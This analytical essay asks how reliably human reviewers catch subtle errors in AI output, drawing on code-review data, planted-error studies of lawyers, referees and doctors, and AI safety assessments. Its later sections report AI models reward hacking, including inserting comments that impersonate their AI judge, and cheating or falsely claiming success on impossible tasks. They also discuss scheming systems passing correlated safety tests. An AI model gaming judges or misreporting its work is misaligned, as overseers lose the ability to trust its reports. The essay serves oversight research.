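Software teams have a routine that resembles oversight of AI. A developer proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, and a colleague is supposed to review it before the team merges it. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it.

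*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

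This is the best evidence against the idea that people who can't keep up with AI output will let a large number of errors through. Reverts became slightly less common among pull requests, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without a written comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many.

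The flat revert rate has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer looked for, or the humans may have skipped the changes least likely to cause trouble. The code may also contain more undiscovered defects, because a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and problems with long-term maintenance, and they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. That is reassuring about errors that make software fail quickly, but much less so about subtle ones.

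The company also met most of the objection's conditions, with skilled staff, generous budgets and an established review process. Yet the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times while the work tripled. Higher stakes for an organisation don't necessarily give its staff more reason to check. The company's headline target counted merged changes, so developers had a clear reason to produce more and a weaker reason to examine each other's work closely.

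Reviewers at this company don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human changes. The fall in human review therefore looks more like a result of volume than of automation bias.

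*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it reflects who uses AI as well as how people treat AI code. The review rate for a group of developers the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents that write code on their own came into use.

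*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in its sample of open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with an AI tool closed without any explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. It calculated a rate for each project first, so that a few huge projects couldn't dominate the result.

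*3100 Opinions* also has the best evidence for the objection. Projects that sometimes merged changes without review skipped it for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests, 41% of the agents' reorganisations of existing code and 25% of the agents' bug fixes. For human changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The teams seem to have focused their reviews on the AI changes they thought could do the most harm. This is a sensible use of limited time if people can tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

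### Duties, time, records and planted errors

Some of the conditions that the objection relies on have much better evidence behind them than others.

A general duty to check is not enough, since every lawyer who signed a fake citation already had one. A duty to make a specific check might work better. In *Jordan*, several lawyers read the motion and each left the citations to someone else, which would have been harder if one named person had been responsible for looking up every case. Calvert reports that the Sixth Circuit has listed six steps for lawyers who use AI tools, but there is no evidence yet on whether such lists change what people do. The radiologists show that people do look when looking is their job, although the radiologists still missed nearly a third of what was there.

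Extra time probably helps when people have too much to review, as at the software company. It helps less when people have time but don't use it well. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve searches for rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding bursts of searches where targets were common and telling people how they had done. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at finding rare targets when they earned more for them, but that rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

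The evidence for keeping a record of checks is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that video-recording people while they search improves their overall detection but does not close the gap between rare and common targets. A record also has to contain something a person could produce only by checking. The software company had a record of every approval, but about half of its pull requests had an approval with no comment. If reviewers had to log what they compared and what they found, the record would be harder to fill in without doing the work, although a determined person could still make it up.

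Planted, or seeded, errors have the strongest evidence. Many countries require airport scanners to occasionally insert fake weapons into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have found one, and US screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues tested whether such plants also help people find real targets. They had 102 students search for a letter T among misshapen Ls, and 10% of the real searches contained a T. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that all contained a T and gave feedback on them. False alarms stayed rare, whereas the bursts of common targets in Wolfe's experiment had increased them.

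Later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and only if they closely resemble real ones. They also may not be more effective than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection more than having two people read each scan.

Planted errors also give reviewers feedback they normally lack. The people who got feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment knew at once whether they were right, but a person who approves an AI system's analysis may never find out. If a supervisor has planted a mistake, the reviewer can find out the same day whether they caught it, and the supervisor can see whether the reviewer is checking at all. A law firm could easily do this by adding one invented case to a draft before a partner reviews it and removing it before filing.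 Planting a subtle error takes an expert who can write a convincing one, and Becker's results suggest that practice on it would do little to help reviewers catch other kinds of mistakes.

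## How often reviewers who do look find subtle errors

The law students in Schwarcz's trial left 11 hallucinations in the work they did with o1-preview. That is weak evidence of how well they spot hallucinations, because nobody counted how many the tool had given them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known set of errors in a document and counting how many each reviewer reports.

Experiments that plant errors rarely record which passages a reviewer examined, so they measure the catch rate (the checking rate multiplied by the detection rate) and not the detection rate alone. The detection rate is at least as high as the catch rate. Referees who report 30% of the planted errors have a detection rate of 30% if they examined every relevant passage and 60% if they examined half.

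### Five kinds of wrong citation

*Who Checks the Citations?*, a study from Princeton University, sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types:

- Nonexistent case: no real case matches the citation.
- Mismatched name: the name belongs to one real case, and the volume and page number belong to another.
- Wrong page: the case is right, but the cited page does not contain the quotation or support the claim.
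- Altered quotation: the quoted words do not appear in the case.
- Misrepresented holding: the case is real but did not decide what the writer says it decided.

Reviewers can find nonexistent cases and mismatched names by checking whether each cited case exists. They have to open the case and compare it with the brief to find the other errors.

The researchers planted errors of each type in excerpts from real briefs. They altered quotations by replacing one or two words with near-synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". Such a change is hard to notice, but it would rarely mislead a judge because the meaning stays the same. Misrepresented holdings can do more harm. One brief had said that certain rules could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge (firing someone in revenge), and the altered version extended this to "any private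 policies". To catch this error, a reviewer has to notice that the court decided something narrower.

The same study's fabrication rates for ChatGPT models, such as 6.57% for GPT-5.1, cover only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. A citation to a real case counted as correct even if the case never decided what it was cited for, so the share of citations with any error must be higher.

Newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document than older ones did, and the cases are less famous. Other courts had typically cited each case in GPT-3.5's output more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. A lawyer may remember what a landmark case decided and notice a false description without looking it up, but has to read the opinion to check a description of an obscure case.

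### What software finds

The benchmark in *Who Checks the Citations?* has 1,300 excerpts. 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when the lawyers are unlikely to have used AI, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements by language models about what real cases decided, which the researchers checked by hand. They tested several AI systems on 390 of the excerpts. Most of the systems were agents, software that could search a case database and the web and read opinions, one step at a time.

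Recall is the share of the errors that the software flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that were right. A system can get perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors (recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (precision), which gives an F1 of about 55%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct, so its F1 was higher, at 68.8%. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. In a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

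The table shows recall for each type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 96.5% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 45.8% |

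Every system did better on nonexistent cases than on misrepresented holdings, which supports the premise that invented cases are among the easiest errors to catch. But people might find the other errors easier or harder than the systems did. The systems did worst on wrong pages mainly because free databases often lack the printed page numbers, which a lawyer with a paid subscription can look up. The same lawyer might not notice that a quotation has "resides" where the opinion has "falls", a difference that software can find by searching for the exact words.

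The GPT-5 agent missed some errors because it didn't finish checking. In 36.7% of the misses the researchers analysed, it had used up its limit of 30 steps before it verified the citation. Another 30.6% came from lapses such as stopping before it had checked everything. These are closer to skipped reviews than to failed ones, and a higher step limit would probably prevent some of them. Without access to sources, GPT-5 had to rely on memory and found only 58.2% of the errors.

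The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten slips in the original briefs that the lawyers had missed, most of them misspelled names and wrong numbers. Several were misquotations. One brief quoted an opinion's "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". Altered quotations therefore got past lawyers in appeal courts before chatbots could have caused them, but we don't know how often, because nobody counted the slips that the lawyers had corrected.

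Whether a holding has been misrepresented is also partly a matter of judgement. A senior expert who reviewed 40 of the benchmark's examples agreed with 95% of the labels, and the rest were borderline. A reviewer who passes a borderline description hasn't clearly missed an error, so human detection rates for this type will depend on whose judgement the researchers treat as correct.

Some errors would pass all five of these checks. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem." In their example, someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks an AI system whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system says yes and cites a real court rule. The cited paragraph does set a 30-day limit, but the next one gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who got this answer on day 40 might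 give up an appeal they could still file. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to check whether the 30-day limit applies to a case against a federal agency, as well as whether the rule contains that limit.

### Journal referees

In the largest experiment on human reviewers, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to each of 607 referees for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. The referees found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of them.

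Referees most often noticed biased randomisation, where a trial does not assign patients to treatments purely by chance and the groups may differ from the start. Over 60% of referees who recommended rejecting a paper found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Biased randomisation is one of the first things a referee should look for in a trial, because it can make a useless drug appear to work.

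A referee might leave an error out of a report because they never examined that part of the paper, examined it and saw nothing wrong, or noticed the problem but didn't mention it. In the last case, the report would understate how many errors the referee found. A referee who has found two fatal flaws, for example, has enough to reject the paper and may stop there. But the referees who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors than those who did. Unreported discoveries therefore probably don't explain most of the misses.

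The scores also leave out false alarms. Schroter and colleagues' averages count only the planted errors that referees found, so a referee who objected to every sentence would score very well. The corresponding measure for software is recall, and GPT-5's results show how misleading high recall can be on its own.

Older experiments produced similar results. In one, 262 referees for an emergency medicine journal missed two-thirds of the ten major errors in a manuscript. In another, 221 referees commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses in a paper. One group in the second experiment didn't know they were in a study, and the groups' results didn't differ significantly. This makes it less likely that the low scores came from referees putting little effort into an artificial exercise.

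Training helped referees find only slightly more errors in Schroter and colleagues' experiment. Before reviewing the later papers, some referees had short face-to-face training and others worked through a short self-taught package. Longer courses might do better, but the result is a bad sign for a company that hopes to prepare people to oversee an AI system with a few hours of instruction.

Telling reviewers exactly what to look at may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* examines 119 reports of medical trials. For each report, a junior researcher who had never refereed a trial used an online tool that asked about nine specific points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome they set out to measure. The juniors judged an average of 6.39 points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. If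 each judgement was either "adequate" or "inadequate", guessing would get an average of 4.5 right, only slightly fewer than the usual process.

The juniors had a short training module as well as the tool, so the tool alone might not explain the difference. But they had far less experience than ordinary referees and still did better, which suggests that referees miss many problems because they don't look for them. A list of questions helps only with the mistakes its author thought of, and most of the nine points concerned whether a report included certain information. Checking for that is closer to looking something up than to noticing that an analysis used blood-pressure readings from the wrong time.

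### Doctors who review AI output

Referees review work by people. Experiments with doctors come closer to AI oversight, because the doctors had to decide what to do with a model's output.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors failed to fix two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

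Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word, and that 13 to 15 doctors left each error in. If the first range refers to the four separate drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited, and another four to eight edited it without fixing the error. Those who edited a draft had clearly read at least part of it, but they may have been improving its tone without comparing it with the patient's record, much as Larry Mason read the motion in *Jordan* for typing errors. So even this experiment doesn't show how many of the doctors did a relevant check.

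*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a much better result, in which human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. Doctors who check a note of their own consultation know what they said, and a misheard word often makes no sense. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to realise that something is missing. A doctor who knows a patient is allergic to penicillin would correct a note that lists the wrong allergy, but might not notice if the allergy was left out.

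*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. Half of the doctors got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

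The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and the doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's was right 76.1% of the time. These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered accuracy in the affected cases by nearly 29 percentage points, to about 62%, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is roughly 76%.

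The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap that bias explains. If doctors working alone would have got 65% of the affected cases right, bad advice did them very little harm, and most of the gap reflects how much good advice helped the other group. If they would have got 85% right alone, bad advice misled many of them. The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training made any difference, because every doctor had it.

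Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, come closer to separating these effects because each measured what the experts concluded without the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated what share of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to agree with the AI about whether the share was above or below 25%. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so bad advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change this percentage, but it made the experts' errors larger.

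*Stuck on Suggestions* calls that 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments, the rate of automation bias. The experts gave in to bad advice at a higher rate than this, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. To find that rate, one would have to divide the 38 by the number of times the AI wrongly contradicted a correct estimate.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) allows a calculation closer to that. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI model, and also diagnosed the cases without it. The model was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses. In 12 of those (10%), a pathologist who had been right without the model adopted its error. The pathologists may have been wrong from the start in some of the other 108, so 10% is a minimum for how often a wrong output ended in a wrong diagnosis. That minimum is still far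 below the two-thirds of faulty drafts that got past the primary care doctors. The model also helped the pathologists correct 477 diagnoses they had got wrong without it.

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a plausible explanation is that people catch more errors when they have an independent answer to compare with the AI's. The pathologists had the tissue in front of them and could form their own opinion of it. Similarly, a doctor who checks a note of a consultation remembers the conversation. The doctors in Biro's simulation started from a finished reply, and nothing forced them to work out what they would have written themselves. Checking whether a cited case exists gives reviewers an independent answer when the case is invented, but for a subtle error they may have to redo much of the original work.

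### Whether the same people miss both kinds of error

Most of these results are averages over many people, and they support the modest claim that reviewers looking for subtle errors often miss them. Inferring that a particular person who missed a fabricated citation would also miss a harder error depends on whether people who miss easy errors also tend to miss hard ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all reviewers are careful and check 90% of everything, while the other half are careless and check 10%. Both groups recognise 99% of the fake citations and 40% of the subtle errors that they check. The careful reviewers then catch 36% of subtle errors and the careless ones 4%, for an average of 20%. The careful reviewers miss 10.9% of fake citations and the careless ones 90.1%, so a reviewer who misses one fake citation has an 89% chance of being careless. That lowers the best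 estimate of the share of subtle errors this reviewer catches from 20% to about 7.5%.

Suppose instead that all reviewers are alike, and each checks a random half of everything. They also catch 20% of subtle errors on average, but a reviewer who misses a fake citation is now just as likely as any other to catch a subtle error, so the estimate for that reviewer stays at 20%. Because the average catch rate is the same in both examples, we can't use it to tell which is closer to the truth.

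There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers find subtle errors. The experiment by Schroter and colleagues has a promising design because the same people reviewed three papers with 14 planted errors in each. But it classed errors as "major" or "minor" by how much they matter, not by how hard they are to find. A minor slip may be harder to notice than a fatal flaw, so comparing the two categories wouldn't show how often reviewers find subtle errors.

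The referees who did not reject the papers found fewer errors overall and were less likely to find biased randomisation, the error that referees noticed most. This doesn't by itself support the pessimists, because the same pattern could arise even if every referee were equally good. Suppose all referees had the same chance of finding any given error, and recommended rejection after finding at least three. Those who rejected a paper would still have found more errors, and would be more likely to have found the most noticeable one, because finding errors made them reject it. To show that some referees are consistently better, a study would have to follow the same referees across papers and check whether those who missed many errors in one also missed many in the next.

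Only one of Biro's 20 doctors fixed all four errors, which is a small clue about whether the same reviewers catch everything. If success depended only on the reviewer, about a third of the doctors would have fixed all four errors and the rest none, giving six or seven perfect scores. If every doctor instead had an independent one-in-three chance with each draft, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one perfect score. The result is therefore compatible with chance, and it rules out a fixed group of good reviewers who caught everything. It doesn't rule out moderate differences between doctors, and it can't be used to compare easy errors with hard ones because nearly the same number of doctors missed each error.

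*Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI systems on both nonexistent cases and misrepresented holdings. Qwen3-8B, the smallest, was the worst at finding both, as we would expect if missing the first kind of error predicted missing the second. But the gap was much smaller on misrepresented holdings. Qwen3-8B found 58.1% of the nonexistent cases, while its larger relative Qwen3.6-27B found all of them. On misrepresented holdings the two scored 45.8% and 48.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash found every nonexistent case and Claude Code missed a few, yet Claude Code did slightly better on misrepresented holdings.

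Among these systems, success on the easy check predicted success on the hard one poorly, and failure on the easy check predicted failure on the hard one only slightly better. These results are at best suggestive about people. Qwen3-8B may miss errors because it uses its search tools badly, whereas a lawyer who misses an invented case usually hasn't searched for it at all. A lawyer's habits might carry over from one check to another much more than a model's weaknesses do.

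Court filings often contain both invented cases and misdescribed real ones, which fits the idea that reviewers who miss one kind of error tend to miss the other. Charlotin's database lists both for *Mata*. But a lawyer who opened none of the sources would have missed both kinds no matter how well they could read a case. By contrast, the Latham & Watkins team seems to have read the article for its substance but missed the wrong title.

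Researchers could test this better by giving each lawyer several briefs that contain both invented cases and misrepresented holdings, and using software to record which sources the lawyer opens. They could then see whether the lawyers who missed the invented cases also missed more of the misrepresented holdings. Limiting the comparison to holdings whose sources the lawyers had opened would show whether those who skip easy checks are also worse at recognising hard errors when they do look.

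## How the mistakes of more capable systems differ from invented cases

Researchers can plant an invented case in a brief because they know exactly what is wrong with it. The error is confined to one citation, the case either exists or doesn't, and anyone can look it up in a public record. The mistakes people worry about from more capable AI systems may have none of these features.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a company that uses AI agents to do most of the research on whether its next AI system is safe to release. That research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. The agents write ten papers, and each offers evidence that the system isn't scheming. But all ten assume the same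 theory of how AI systems behave, so if the theory is wrong, they all fail.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and that each paper reports one test. A system that isn't scheming passes every test. There is a 20% chance that the theory behind the test is wrong. A scheming system passes half the time if the theory is right and every time if it is wrong, so its chance of passing any one test is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%.

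If each test relied on a separate theory, a scheming system would pass all ten only about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power), and the chance that a system with ten passes is scheming would also be about 0.6%. If all ten tests rely on the same theory, a scheming system passes them all about 20% of the time, because one wrong theory lets it through every test. The chance that it is scheming after ten passes is then about 17%. A company that treated the ten papers as independent would report 0.6% instead of 17%, even though every result was accurate and every citation genuine.

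A law firm could split the 60 citations in a brief among six junior lawyers, and each could check their share without reading the rest of the brief. Splitting the ten papers among ten reviewers wouldn't work, because the mistake lies in how the papers fit together, and each reviewer could read one carefully and find nothing wrong.

Two honest people who look up a case in the same database will agree on whether it is there, but they may well disagree about how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a larger one. Bowkis and colleagues call the second kind of judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. Without an agreed answer, a company can't easily measure how often its reviewers catch errors, because nobody can plant an error without knowing that it is one. Transformer's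 *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the safety researchers consulted for the article knew of no public test of whether an AI system is fit to do safety research, and of no agreement on what would count as good enough.

No public record shows how an unreleased system will behave once it can do serious harm, and nobody can safely find out by letting it try. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system.

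Some legal errors already fall between invented cases and the mistakes of more capable systems. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) describes a Colorado filing in which a man representing himself presented one holding as the opposite of what the court had decided. The error is in one place and a reader can check it against the available opinion, but confirming that the case exists won't expose it.

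### Five reasons to expect harder errors

Research by people contains errors like these too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors will be harder to find in research by AI systems. They give five reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

The best-supported reason is that developers train AI systems to win people's approval, which discourages the errors that raters notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose a system makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers recognise 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they recognise 10%. If training removes exactly the errors that people recognise, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain. Reviewers who still recognise 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones will now detect 18% of all errors, down from 50%. The output contains half as many errors as before, but reviewers who now find very few might wrongly conclude that almost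 none are left.

Training for approval can also add errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge approved the solution. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer of them were right. The model began to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such a comment. These comments would presumably not fool a human judge, but the paper also cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can reward convincing but false output.

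There is also good evidence that AI systems share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

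Using one AI model to catch another's mistakes may become less reliable as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

A forecast or a multiple-choice question leaves few ways to be wrong, so AI systems are more likely to give the same wrong answer. By contrast, when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of a dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, and anyone who compared the answers would have noticed the disagreement. Asking a second AI system may therefore expose an invented source but do little to expose a wrong conclusion that many models reach.

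The main risk from the volume of AI research is that people may check a smaller share of it. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as output grew, though reverts did not become more common. A company could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers so that people have time to read them properly. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

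AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. Real examples are less alarming. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found 16 recurring weaknesses in AI-written reviews of scientific papers that human reviews did not share. The main ones were a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents and exaggerating minor problems. Scientists who knew the subject could recognise all of these.

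The remaining reason is that research on superhuman systems might rely on arguments that no person can follow. This reason has the least evidence because it is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. If it came true, extra time and motivation wouldn't help reviewers, because they can't recognise a mistake in an argument they don't understand at all.

### Finding out too late

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later results expose it. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But correction can take a long time. Transformer describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that helped guide research for nearly 20 years despite containing clear evidence of fraud.

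Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this process at all. If an assessment is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases two weeks after the brief arrived, before the judge had relied on them. The first sign of an error in a safety assessment might be the harm that the assessment was supposed to prevent.

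Safety researchers can still get feedback by testing their methods on current systems, which often misbehave openly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The developers could count these failures only because they knew the tasks were impossible. A false claim about a task that might be possible is harder to spot, and methods that work on today's systems may not work on much more capable ones.

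### Invented cases as an unfamiliar mistake

Invented cases were an unfamiliar mistake too. Lawyers have always known that an opponent might stretch a holding or cite an overruled decision, but they rarely had to ask whether the case existed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that invented citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. Someone had to make one up on purpose and risk a career by filing it, so a properly formatted citation was strong evidence of a real case. Language models can produce properly formatted citations to cases that don't exist. Charlotin told the news agency AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that no lawyer knows all past cases, so a lawyer has to look up a citation to know whether it is real.

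On this reading, Schwartz and others missed the invented cases because the error was new, and how easy it was to find mattered much less. Their failures would then be a reason to expect trouble whenever AI systems start to make a kind of mistake that people haven't learned to look for, but little evidence of whether people can find difficult mistakes of a kind they already expect.

*As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (The Daily Record, 2026) describes a case in which a federal judge in Maryland asked two partners at the firm Quinn Patton to explain inaccurate quotations in several briefs. They said that they had researched the cases in Westlaw and that the firm had used an AI system only to edit the briefs, but that the tool had introduced errors. If so, they avoided the well-known risk of asking a chatbot for cases but missed the less familiar risk that an editing tool will change the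 words inside quotation marks. The firm then stopped using the tool on documents that cite cases.

But novelty can't explain everything. Brent Britton, a technology lawyer, told the newspaper that after the first reports he had thought, "OK, the profession has learned its lesson," but the number of recorded cases involving American lawyers kept rising. Wilkins knew that Claude had made up quotations in his first draft, but still filed the second without reading it. The firm in *Jordan* also filed more than a dozen real citations that did not support its claims, a mistake lawyers were making long before AI.

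The records contain people who didn't know about this kind of error and people who knew and still didn't check. Warnings can help the first group, but only after someone has found the error. Lawyers heard about invented cases because opponents and judges repeatedly exposed them in public, often naming the lawyers who had cited them. People who review safety assessments might get no such warning about a new kind of mistake.

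### Software that checks citations

The counterargument is that tools for catching errors will improve as the errors get harder, as is already happening with citations. The Daily Record describes a growing market in software that scans a brief and flags cases that may not exist or may not support the argument. Britton co-founded one such company, CiteSentinel. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents automatically at filing or even earlier. They compare this to a recent project in which Stanford and Los Angeles County used AI tools to look for defects in default judgments, which courts issue when one side fails to respond.

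Automatic screening could nearly solve the problem of invented cases, because a program runs the same search on every citation and nobody has to remember to start it. AI checkers catch misrepresented holdings less often. The software needs the text of the opinion to find them, and many opinions are available only in paid databases, while some aren't available even there.

People still have to decide which of the software's warnings are correct. Lawyers can also rely on the wrong tool, as Feldman did with his three rounds of AI review. The main problem for a safety assessment is that no database lists the true conclusions about unreleased AI systems.

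### AI critics

AI systems can also look for subtle errors. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and three AI models. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms by the best human referee for each paper to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% of those by the models, depending on the model. But the models' correct criticisms were more often significant. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best referees'.

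About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human referee had made, and roughly four-fifths of those were correct. A journal that adds an AI critic should therefore find some real problems that its referees would have missed. About one in six of the AI's criticisms will be wrong, so someone has to check them. Checking is often easier than finding a flaw from scratch, because each criticism comes with a particular passage and a reason.

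Replacing all the referees would be riskier. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers in pairs. About 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Three AI critics together raised only 46% of the points human referees had made, though this comparison is a little unfair to the models because each was limited to five criticisms per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine measures, but 49.4% agreed that the AI reviews had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Neither study planted errors, so we can't tell how many problems both the AI systems and the humans missed.

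### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The judge may not be able to find a mistake alone, but each debater has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. The three researchers hoped that it would be harder to keep up a convincing lie than to expose one.

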